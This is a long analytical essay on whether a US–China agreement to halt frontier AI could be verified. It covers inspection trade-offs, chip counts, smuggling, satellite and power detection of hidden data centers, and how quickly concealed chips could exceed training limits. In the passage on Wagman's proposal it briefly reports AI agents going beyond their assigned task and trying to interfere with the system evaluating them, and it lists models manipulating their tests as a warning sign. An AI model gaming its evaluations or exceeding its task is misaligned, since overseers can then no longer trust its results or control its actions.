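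The same critic thinks most chips break after about five years of use, which would help the team's case if the cheaters couldn't replace them. He also doubts that China or the United States would run a covert project if they were frightened enough to sign.

Timing could matter as much as any of this. The scenario's deal begins about a year before AI can automate coding. A member of the team says covert projects would be much more worrying if the deal began deep into an intelligence explosion, when AI is already speeding up its own development, because the cheaters would start with better models and have less left to do.

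The team expects that by 2040, reliable lie detectors and better ways to audit AI without exposing secrets would make the governments very confident that no covert project existed. An outside review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, agrees that lie detection would make the deal more stable, but notes that AI would be of little help with enforcement when the deal begins. One of the scenario's authors puts the chance of such lie detectors at about two in three if AI stops at expert level, and says the plan doesn't depend on them. Without them, the team still thinks somebody would very probably detect a project of this size, but it is less sure.

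The team acknowledges uncertainty in the model. Many members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, and they still have what they call heated disagreements about how fast AI would improve once it automates research. They also concede that a version of Plan A that mainly limited computing and left algorithms alone would be easier to enforce, because inspectors can count chips. But hidden chips would then be a larger share of the total, and cheaters could use every new algorithm the rest of the world discovered.

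## The case that verification will fail, and the smaller deals offered instead

MIRI and the AI Futures Project both expect that sufficiently frightened governments would let each other inspect their data centers. Critics doubt this for two reasons. Inspections might make the inspected country less safe, in which case it would refuse them or allow too few to show whether it is complying. The United States and China might also never discuss inspections, because they would disagree about who gains from the deal.

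### Inspectors see more than they came for

Two rivals who agreed to stop an arms race could keep the same balance of power and save money, yet they rarely agree. A country can dispel fears that it is secretly cheating by opening its territory to inspectors, but Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that countries refuse because an inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also learns how to attack it. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. A deal needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but that much inspection could tempt the inspecting country to exploit what it has learned.

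An example with invented numbers, simpler than their model, shows how this can block a deal. Suppose two countries each get 5 without a deal and 10 with one. If the host of the inspections cheats, it gets 25 if nobody notices and 5 if inspectors catch it. With a detection chance of *p*, cheating is worth 25 − 20*p* on average, so the host complies only if *p* is at least 75%. The inspecting country can also break the deal, using what it learns to attack or race ahead. Suppose this is worth 4 + 10*p*, since more thorough inspections reveal more. Once *p* passes 60%, breaking the deal is worth more to the inspecting country than keeping it, so the host won't allow inspections that good. But the host would cheat under weaker inspections, so there is no deal, although both countries would have been better off with one.

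| Version of the example | Detection chance needed to deter cheating | Highest detection chance that is safe for the host | Deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 75% | 60% | no |
| Inspections reveal half as much | 75% | 100% | yes |
| Undetected cheating is worth 15 | 50% | 60% | yes |

Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections gave away no military advantage, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, and would never require perfect inspections. Reducing the temptation also reduces the monitoring a deal needs. A limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden weapons change the balance of power less when a hundred are already allowed.

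Their most striking historical case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspections. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein at the time, the CIA had penetrated inspection teams, and the office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also ran Saddam's personal security. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. A government that kept inspectors out of a military data center might be hiding a banned training run, or it might only be protecting its war plans.

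Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the dockyards, but not armies or aircraft. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed how little war material it had left.

The 1987 missile treaty is more encouraging. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept them on its own territory. Negotiators later settled on narrower inspections, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones.

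People searching for hidden data centers would probably raise many false alarms, which favours the sceptics. The model has no false alarms, but Coe and Vaynman note that frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain, because a country could be punished even if it complied.

### How the problem could feed on itself

Mark Daley, chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, thinks AI could make the trade-off worse. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), he borrows a comparison from Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023). Missile silos are large, fixed and hard to mistake for anything else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may contain many trade secrets. An AI data center falls somewhere in between. It is large and its electricity use is easy to notice, but the same chips may serve a company's customers, its researchers and an intelligence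 agency. Someone measuring the size of a training run could learn how quickly the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

Daley argues that these difficulties reinforce each other:

1. A government fears espionage, so it restricts what inspectors can see.
2. The inspectors are then less sure that it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement in the other country use the doubt to demand stricter checks.
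4. Stricter checks would expose more secrets, so the fear of espionage grows.

As AI improves, a rival can learn more from the data used to verify compliance. Software that can spot a banned training run in power records and satellite images can also work out how often a lab runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. The rival can keep the data and analyse it again with newer models, so the host has to guess what those models might extract from it.

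Power metering is one example of how limited access leaves doubt. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the verifier reads a trusted meter outside the chips, while the operator controls the workload, number formats and clock speeds. The meter reveals little about the model, but it can't confirm by itself that the declared job ran. That requires another method, such as rerunning the job, for which the verifier needs access to the code and data unless cryptography can keep them hidden.

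The third step is political. Citing Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley says that technical evidence narrows the range of reasonable standards but politicians decide how much doubt to accept. Opponents of a nuclear test ban exploited this by stressing the assumptions most favourable to a cheater. Opponents of a compute limit could do the same, since they can always imagine a smaller cluster or a training run split among more companies.

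Each step is plausible, but Daley gives no evidence about how strong the loop would be. It could also stabilize, as it did in the missile talks, when the Americans reduced their demands after seeing what they would have to give up under intrusive inspections. Daley thinks governments could slow the loop by testing monitoring equipment together before their negotiating positions harden. He wants them to measure what each method detects and what information it leaks, so that anyone asking for more access has to point to a weakness the tests found.

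### Checks that keep secrets

The main technical reply is to have software do the inspecting, as in the Oxford Martin report's plan for neutral data centers. Harack (2026) points out in *AI Verification* that a human inspector may remember anything he sees, but both sides can read a program beforehand and confirm that it reports only the result. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated this kind of check with private data from more than one organisation.

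If this worked perfectly, inspections would give away no military advantage, and by Coe and Vaynman's theorem a deal would be possible however tempting it was to cheat. The existing approach uses confidential computing, a security feature of recent Nvidia chips that industry developed for commercial purposes. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models, but he wouldn't bet on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it.

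Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, reach a similar view about large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months. Three of the six methods they describe are technical: security features built into the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. They expect that states could get around all three until research makes substantial progress. The other three methods, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, need no new technology but are the most likely to make a host fear espionage.

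*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record raw evidence of a cluster's activity without using a processor that both countries have to trust. Verifiers would still need other methods to judge from that evidence whether the work was allowed.

Daley wants any such system to pass a test he calls filterability, which requires that the inspected country be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. He cites work that reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but considers it conjecture that a whole monitoring regime could do this against a state.

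None of this helps with undeclared sites. To confirm that a military base contains no data center, somebody has to visit the base or spy on it, so the old trade-off still applies. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, for example, provided comprehensive monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives. Coe and Vaynman defend that compromise, arguing that Iran might have found full access too dangerous to accept. An AI agreement with the same compromise would be weakest at the sites where a government would most likely put a covert project.

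### Who would gain from the deal

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, a July 2026 critique of Plan A, Dave Friedman argues that better monitoring would not fix the plan's main problem. He says both governments could fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who keeps the technological lead, who inspects sites with military links and who sets the limits.

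Plan A attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up. Friedman thinks those concessions are the ones Washington is most likely to reject, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. He also doubts that understanding the danger would change the minds of China's leaders. They might understand it and still prefer weaker AI they control to a stronger international system that exposes their research and constrains their military.

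Friedman also objects that neither state has all the abilities Plan A requires. China can direct companies and build infrastructure quickly, but is poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military work. The United States has stronger legal institutions, but has to deal with private owners, Congress and the courts. Under Plan A, each country would have to acquire the other's strengths within about three years. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would also want something in return for their help with the chip supply.

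Another critic points out that Plan A explains how governments would watch each other but not how they would decide together what to forbid. The AI Futures Project replied that its loose arrangement would still be better than the status quo, and that it would welcome a better one. It also accepts that a country that is falling behind will generally want a deal more than the leader does.

Recent diplomacy fits the sceptics' view. Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, predicted that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping would agree on little about AI when they met in Washington in September 2026. The summit ended without an AI safety deal, and Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, suggested that it might be remembered as a fatal blunder. But the failure is little evidence about whether verification would work, because the two governments never got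 far enough to try it. MIRI's claim is about what they could do if they wanted a halt. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) likewise assumes "substantial political will". Friedman's criticism is stronger against Plan A, which offers a detailed path to an agreement and therefore needs to include reasons why both sides would take it.

### Does fear of extinction change the bargain?

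If leaders shared MIRI's belief that superintelligence would kill the winner of the race too, Friedman's question of who keeps the lead would matter much less. Baker and colleagues point out that extreme threats have led rivals to cooperate before, as in the Cuban Missile Crisis. They think an AI-enabled terrorist attack, a near miss or clear experimental evidence of danger might have the same effect.

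Suppose the host's leader in the earlier example thinks that undetected cheating might produce an AI that kills everyone, and scores that outcome as 0. If he puts the risk at 10%, inspectors need a 71% chance of catching him, which is still above the 60% he can safely allow. A deal becomes possible when he puts the risk at about 30%. At 50%, a one-in-three chance of detection is enough. If he scored extinction at −100 instead, the same chance of detection would deter him at a risk of only 10%. So leaders' estimates of the risk of extinction matter, and so does how much worse they consider it than losing to a rival.

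All of this assumes that the rival is complying. A leader who suspects the rival of cheating faces much of the danger whether or not he cheats too. Governments that fear extinction would also see a missed violation as more dangerous, so each would probably demand more intrusive checks. Extinction risk could therefore make a deal far more attractive while raising the standard of verification it must meet.

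### Declaring large training runs

Daley instead proposes an agreement that would give warning of large training runs without limiting their size. The United States and China would declare in advance any training run above an agreed amount of computing on covered chips, and allow monitoring of it. Undeclared runs above that amount would be illegal.

National laws would require labs, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run technical body would compare the records with chip inventories and other evidence, and could ask for controlled access to a site if it found discrepancies. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and on the penalties, such as tougher inspections or suspended market access.

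Daley's regime should be easier to sustain than a halt because a country gains less by cheating. A country that secretly trains a model during a halt may be the only one making progress, whereas under Daley's regime its rival can keep developing too. Verifiers also wouldn't have to police research or judge whether a model is too capable.

Verifiers would still have to find undeclared runs, which means tracking chips, searching for hidden data centers and noticing when someone splits a run among several companies or countries. They would have to do this quickly, because a warning is of little use once a model has been trained and copied. The compute threshold would also become outdated as algorithms improve and because developers can get better results from a model by using more computing power when they run it, without a new training run.

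Daley admits that his regime needs a rivalry in which both countries expect any lead to be temporary. Each may then value the warning more than its own secrecy. A leader that expects a lasting advantage has little reason to join. If China declared a run that American experts considered catastrophic, the agreement would give Washington notice but no right to stop it.

### Agreeing when to brake

Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to work on international rules against terrorist financing, wants an agreement that does include a brake. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes that the two countries choose warning signs in advance and agree to slow or pause specified kinds of development when those signs show that danger is approaching faster than safeguards can keep up. The signs could include:

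- AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests
- sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities
- unusual growth in the use of computing power
- development methods that make AI systems much harder for people to oversee.

In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Wagman (2026) accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but wants cheating to be detectable and costly enough that compliance makes strategic sense. Her model is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. Independent panels would assess both companies and states. Those that complied would gain trust and market access, and those that didn't would face rising costs. She thinks a broad coalition such as the G20 would have to back any understanding between Washington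 and Beijing.

The proposal spares both countries a halt until they see a reason for one, but verifiers would have to learn a great deal. Growth in computing is the only warning sign on the list that outsiders have much chance of seeing themselves. They need access to the labs to measure how much research AI is doing or to tell whether a model is manipulating its tests. Wagman thinks that evaluators inside companies, as Amodei proposed, could help with this, but she acknowledges that they don't solve the problem between rival states. A covert project would have no evaluators and would report no warning signs.

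The two governments would also have to agree that a warning sign had appeared. Wagman mentions an incident in which AI agents went beyond their assigned task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. That sounds close to one of her warning signs, but a government that wanted to protect its lead could call it an isolated fault. If both governments agreed to pause, each would have to verify that the other had stopped, much as under MIRI's halt, and do so at short notice. The money-laundering system can tolerate many small failures, but a single undetected AI project might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

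Other proposals avoid these difficulties by requiring less. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposed "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would improve safety on its own, because binding agreements are probably out of reach for now. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* favours regular exchanges of technical information without traded concessions. Neither government would have to prove much under these proposals, but a government that fears being overtaken if it holds back would get no assurance that its rival was holding back too.

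## How much computing power could stay hidden

Participants in this debate generally expect verifiers to miss some chips. MIRI's team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape detection, and in Scott Alexander's summary of Plan A, governments track down 98.5% of the world's stock. Verifiers can look for hidden buildings using satellites and electricity records, or trace chips through sales records and informants. Smaller buildings are harder to spot, and chips are harder to trace once somebody has lied about their destination.

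### What satellites can see

Satellite images can show a data center's cooling equipment, though not its chips. The research group Epoch AI catalogues large AI data centers, and its *Methodology* lists three features that together distinguish them from warehouses and factories: cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. The group estimates a site's power use from the number and size of its fans, and thinks 80% of these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

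Koopmanschap and Barten worked out how the cooling evidence fades as a site shrinks. Their comparisons use American buildings.

| Site (H100-equivalents) | Power | Visible cooling | Similar equipment elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | an array of tall cooling towers, or a large water-cooled chiller plant | cooling towers at 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 m², but only 3% of smaller ones |
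| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on a roof or concrete pad | central chillers at 3% of commercial buildings, including hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | a few outdoor air-conditioning units beside a 12-metre container | packaged air conditioning at 43% of commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 m², so its cooling equipment looks far too large for the building. The cooling for a site with 1,000 could belong to a hotel, and a site with 100 shows nothing unusual. Even the largest site could be hard to find. The United States has nearly six million commercial buildings, so 3% of the smaller ones is well over 100,000, and analysts would have to pick out the few with unusually large cooling towers.

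Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 MW if nobody is trying to hide them, and may fail below that. The figure rests on a test of one open-source program, written by Joshua Clymer, that recognises data centers in satellite images. The program recognised every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the test doesn't show whether the program would detect them. The four misses are also weak evidence about smaller sites, since a program that could detect half of them would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

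Searching a whole country could also be harder than the test suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how often the classifier mistakes an ordinary building for a data center. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* finds that satellite images work well for following construction at a known site but poorly for finding data centers from scratch. It concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. Epoch AI's researchers recognised a group of Amazon data centers in Mississippi only after reading which county they were in. They also found that Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, though one of these data centers can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI expects the design to become less viable as chips use more power in less space.

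Images are much more useful once verifiers know where to look. In April 2025 the developer of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists compared this claim with an image from earlier that month that showed unfinished foundations. In Memphis, an aerial photograph showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data center, which had been offered permits for 15. Verifiers could check a government's declarations in the same way.

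How much computing power fits within 10 MW depends on the chips. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia provides about 81,000 H100-equivalents from 170 MW. At that rate, a 10 MW site would hold fewer than 5,000. By Epoch AI's figures, Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center by computing power, provides about two and a half times as much computing power per megawatt. China could therefore hide more computing power within 10 MW by using smuggled American chips than by using its own.

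The limit on hidden computing power will also rise as chips improve. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024, and the record for electrical power every ten months. Together these trends imply that computing power per megawatt grows about 40% a year. A 10 MW site with the best chips could hold roughly 12,000 H100-equivalents today and 25,000 by the start of 2029, while looking the same in satellite images.

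### Electricity records and other sensors

Most commercial buildings use less electricity at night, but a data center's load is high and nearly constant. Utilities can easily see a steady load of 10 MW, but they can't tell from the load alone that it comes from AI chips, because smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency miners also run around the clock. Cryptocurrency miners have at least 137 sites in the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low because it misses many in China. A 100 kW site would be one of millions of mid-size commercial customers.

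Power records work best alongside images, because an ordinary-looking building that draws a steady 10 MW is worth inspecting. But verifiers need the utility's cooperation to get the records, and a site that generates its own electricity won't appear in them.

Other sensors have narrower uses. Aircraft take sharper pictures than satellites, but the pictures still show only the outside of a building, and the country can refuse to let them fly over it. Intercepted communications reveal little, since most of the traffic in a training run stays inside the cluster. Seismic and acoustic sensors can pick up vibration from cooling equipment, even when the equipment is underground, but they have to be near the site, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

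All these methods detect running chips. Chips stored in a warehouse use almost no power and give off no heat, so verifiers would have to find them through records or people.

Koopmanschap and Barten judge, with a lot of uncertainty, that nobody can rule out a deliberately hidden government site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Nobody has published a test in which one team hides a data center and another looks for it.

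### Counting chips from the factory

Koopmanschap and Barten also estimate that investigators could trace all but roughly a million of the world's AI chips. They start from Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million, which is evidently in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of these to named companies, attributed 1.12 million to Chinese buyers and put 3.36 million under "other". Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the 4.5 million that Epoch AI had not linked to named companies.

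That million is an educated guess, and the true number could be much lower. Many of the "other" owners aren't hiding. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, government-backed projects, businesses with their own clusters, and national laboratories. Inspectors with the legal power to examine company accounts could find most of them quickly. They could start with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which Epoch AI estimates owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

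But the count isn't precise enough to show whether a million chips are missing. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 the group found it had failed to subtract Oracle's chips from the "other" category, which inflated that category and the world total by about a million H100-equivalents. In most of the 90% ranges for chip sales in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the upper end is about twice the lower end. The sales count also covers only the five largest chip designers, so it leaves out about 200,000 H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk attributes to smaller Chinese firms such as Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit.

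Researchers have become much better at locating AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten say Epoch AI had traced 15% of the world's AI chips to specific data centers. By September 2026 that share had reached 44%, and Epoch AI's estimate for December 3 was 46%, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Its list now includes 96 data centers with a combined capacity of 15.1 gigawatts. The remaining chips aren't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI has concentrated on large, recent and mostly American sites. It thinks data centers below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing power.

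All these totals go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and its *AI chips* puts the growth in quarterly sales since 2024 at about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued through 2026, the 20 million chips at the end of 2025 would be about 50 million now, and 5% of the total would be about 2.5 million missing chips instead of a million. If governments spent a year agreeing on a declaration before they started tracking chips at the factory, most of the world's chips might have been made after the date the declaration covered.

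### What smuggling reveals about sales records

American export controls offer a test of how well sales records track chips when someone wants to hide where they go. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In October 2023, Grunewald and Fist had given even odds that a concerted smuggling effort would move more than 12,500 chips in 2024, about one-eleventh of their later estimate.

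In one reported case, a company in eastern China wanted about 2,400 H100s. A broker helped it set up a Malaysian front company and rented space in a Malaysian data center, where the chips stayed for some weeks in case Nvidia sent someone to inspect them, before going to China. An inspector who visited during those weeks would have found every chip in its declared place, so a single visit proves little about where chips will be a month later.

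Two later estimates are higher than the one from CNAS. ChinaTalk puts the total for 2024 and 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents, while Epoch AI's median through 2025 is 660,000. The three estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS model.

Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. Its estimate of how many left legitimate supply chains, based on indictments and press investigations, was about 530,000 H100-equivalents. Its estimate of how many reached buyers, based on the number of Chinese resellers and the size of their deals, was about 700,000. It is reassuring that the estimates roughly agree, but both require a guess about how much smuggling nobody noticed. For diverted chips, Epoch AI assumes that investigators have exposed between 10% and 80%, with a median of 25%, partly based on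 detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If all the public allegations, which cover nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, were true, the total would be nearly 3 million at a 10% detection rate and less than 400,000 at 80%.

A single case can change these estimates a lot. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors accused people at Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware.

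Investigators can also compare two countries' records of the same trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but aggregate statistics like these don't show who has them. By contrast, C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched for individual shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia and found 50, worth about $13.4 million.

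A joint register of chips would make smuggling harder, but companies holding chips that had already been smuggled would have to admit to buying them in order to register them.

### China's total and the first declaration

The first declaration under an agreement would have to include those chips. American officials would judge whether China's declaration was complete by comparing it with their own estimate. ChinaTalk has publicly estimated that China has access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

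| Source of computing power | Median (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips abroad that Chinese users rent remotely | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk analyst independently estimated how much computing Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also got about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk is confident in the figure only to within a factor of ten. Analysts at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat Epoch AI's data on China's computing clusters as a lower bound, because its coverage is limited and China publishes little.

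The last row of the table covers chips outside China, mostly in Southeast Asia. Chinese companies can use these chips, but the host countries would have to declare them. The other three rows add up to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China, with a combined 90% range of roughly 1.4 to 2.7 million if the errors in the three estimates are independent.

Suppose China then declared 1.6 million. That declaration could be honest, or China could be hiding another million. If China honestly declared 1.3 million, American officials might accuse it of cheating. They could not settle either case by comparing totals.

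Governments could disagree even about the unit of measurement. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put China's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025 (one petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ operations a second). That equals about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, but 0.8 million if it refers to 8-bit, so a treaty would have to specify which precision to use.

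Governments that share records with each other could estimate each other's computing power much more accurately than outsiders can. The range for legal purchases is narrow because the sellers are public companies that publish accounts. Inspectors could get similar precision for Chinese-made chips if they had production records from Huawei and its suppliers. Smuggled chips would remain the hardest to estimate, since the top of that range is about seven times the bottom and nobody has complete records. Plan A's cash rewards and amnesty are meant for holders of chips like these.

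### What informants can add

Much of what the public knows about chip smuggling comes from people who talked about it. Smugglers have to advertise to find customers, which also makes it easier for journalists to find them. In 2024, Wall Street Journal reporters counted more than 70 distributors of banned chips online and contacted 25 of them. A government hiding chips it already has wouldn't need to advertise. If its hidden sites were small, they would also employ few people, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect such sites to leave fewer traces of any kind.

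Paying informants might help reveal hidden computing power. Grunewald and Fist want the United States to pay for tips about chip smuggling, through a programme modelled on one for securities fraud that has helped collect at least $7 billion in penalties since 2011. Informants in the securities programme report companies to an authority that can protect informants. Someone who exposed their own government's secret project would take a much bigger risk, and might have to leave the country first.

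### The record on hidden nuclear sites

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem for decades. In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites and found no violation, while Iraq was building secret uranium enrichment plants elsewhere. Some of these plants were designed to use a method that other countries had abandoned because it used so much electricity. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American target list included two nuclear sites, but inspectors found more than twenty after the war.

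Foreign governments and exiles had more success later, though often with help from inside:

- **Natanz, Iran.** An Iranian exile group revealed this enrichment plant in August 2002, before it had enriched any uranium.
- **Al Kibar, Syria.** American analysts had noticed the building on satellite images, where it looked like a plain box. Photographs from inside showed in 2007 that it was a nuclear reactor, and Israel bombed it that September.
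- **Fordow, Iran.** Western intelligence agencies watched Iran build this plant inside a mountain for several years before the American, British and French leaders exposed it in September 2009.
- **Yongbyon, North Korea.** In November 2010, officials showed the American scientist Siegfried Hecker a hall that they said held 2,000 centrifuges. It stood in a complex that satellites had photographed for years, but no foreign government had announced its existence.

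Outsiders found the two Iranian plants and the Syrian reactor before those sites had produced anything dangerous. This record is encouraging, but it can't include sites that nobody has found.

Hidden AI sites would probably be harder to identify than hidden uranium enrichment plants. Enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can collect on a cloth years later, whereas a training run leaves no physical residue once the chips are gone. There are also thousands of legitimate data centers and very few legitimate enrichment plants. AI verifiers' main advantage is that a country can build centrifuges in its own workshops but can't make advanced AI chips without a large and conspicuous factory.

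Past estimates of weapons stockpiles have been both too high and too low. In the late 1950s, American intelligence projected that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. After satellites photographed the launch sites, analysts estimated in September 1961 that it had 10 to 25, and the actual number seems to have been about four. Western analysts later underestimated the number of Soviet warheads. Russia's atomic energy minister said in 1993 that the stockpile had peaked at 45,000, about a third more than they had believed. In 2002, American intelligence estimated that Iraq had 100 to 500 tonnes of chemical weapons agents, but investigators later found no such stockpile.

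Satellites corrected the missile estimate because those missiles needed large fixed launch sites, but they couldn't see warheads in storage. Similarly, satellites could probably detect a running cluster of 100,000 H100s but would struggle to detect a thousand chips in an office building.

South Africa shows that a full declaration can succeed. It secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It later gave inspectors the operating records of its enrichment plant, and after about two years they reported no sign that anything was missing. South Africa wanted to be believed and had little reason to keep a reserve, unlike a government worried that a rival might cheat.

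### How many sites a large reserve would need

A million H100-equivalents could not stay hidden in one place, because they would have about as much computing power as Colossus 2, which draws nearly a gigawatt. A government would have to divide them among small sites, each of which would risk discovery.

Suppose each site holds 10,000 H100-equivalents and has a 3% chance of discovery each year, an invented figure that assumes good concealment. If discoveries are independent, the chance that every site stays hidden is:

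| Hidden H100-equivalents | Sites | After one year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 97% | 86% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 74% | 22% |
| 500,000 | 50 | 22% | less than 0.1% |
| 1 million | 100 | 5% | practically zero |

Real discoveries would not be independent. One defector from the office that bought the chips could expose all the sites, while a very disciplined security service could protect them all for longer than the table suggests. If only one site in a hundred were discovered, the government would still have 99% of its hidden chips, although everyone would then know that it had cheated.

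On these assumptions, a competent government could probably hide tens of thousands of H100-equivalents for years, and might manage 100,000. Hiding 500,000, the top of MIRI's range, would take exceptional secrecy or much larger sites that satellites had missed. The AI Futures Project's median of about 1.5 million is for a deal in 2029. If a 10 MW site can hold 25,000 H100-equivalents by then, 1.5 million would take 60 sites. With a 3% chance of discovery per site each year, the chance of keeping all 60 secret for a year would be about 16%. Chips in storage might stay hidden longer, but the government would have to run them, and risk discovery, to train anything.

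## Whether hidden chips would be enough to build dangerous AI

A government that kept 10,000 H100-equivalents hidden could break the training limit in MIRI's draft within days. It is much harder to say whether the government could build a dangerous AI, because nobody knows how much computing that would take. The amount also falls every year as developers find better ways to train models.

### How quickly a hidden cluster could break the limits

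Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so this estimate assumes that each H100 averages 40% of its peak speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At that speed, 16 chips would take 10²⁴ / (16 × 4 × 10¹⁴) seconds, or about five years, to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Ten thousand chips would take about three days.

| Hidden H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
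|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years | 5,000 years |
| 1,000 | 1 month | 8 years | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 1 month | 9.5 months |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 6 days | 2 months |

MIRI's draft bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, while *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* set the limit at 10²⁷. Leading models in 2025 took 10 to 100 times as much computing as MIRI's limit, or about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025). With 10,000 hidden chips, a developer could repeat the largest of those runs in under ten months.

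None of those 2025 models was a superintelligence, so a government could violate MIRI's limit without building anything dangerous. The calculation also covers only one successful run. A real project also needs chips for experiments, failed runs and using the models it has already trained, which is why the AI Futures Project expects a covert effort with 500,000 chips to take more than a decade.

On the other hand, a cheater could start with copies of existing models, which would survive the agreement, and training them further can add a lot of capability. After pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of training, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text. But *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts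 tasks and learns from its successes and failures.

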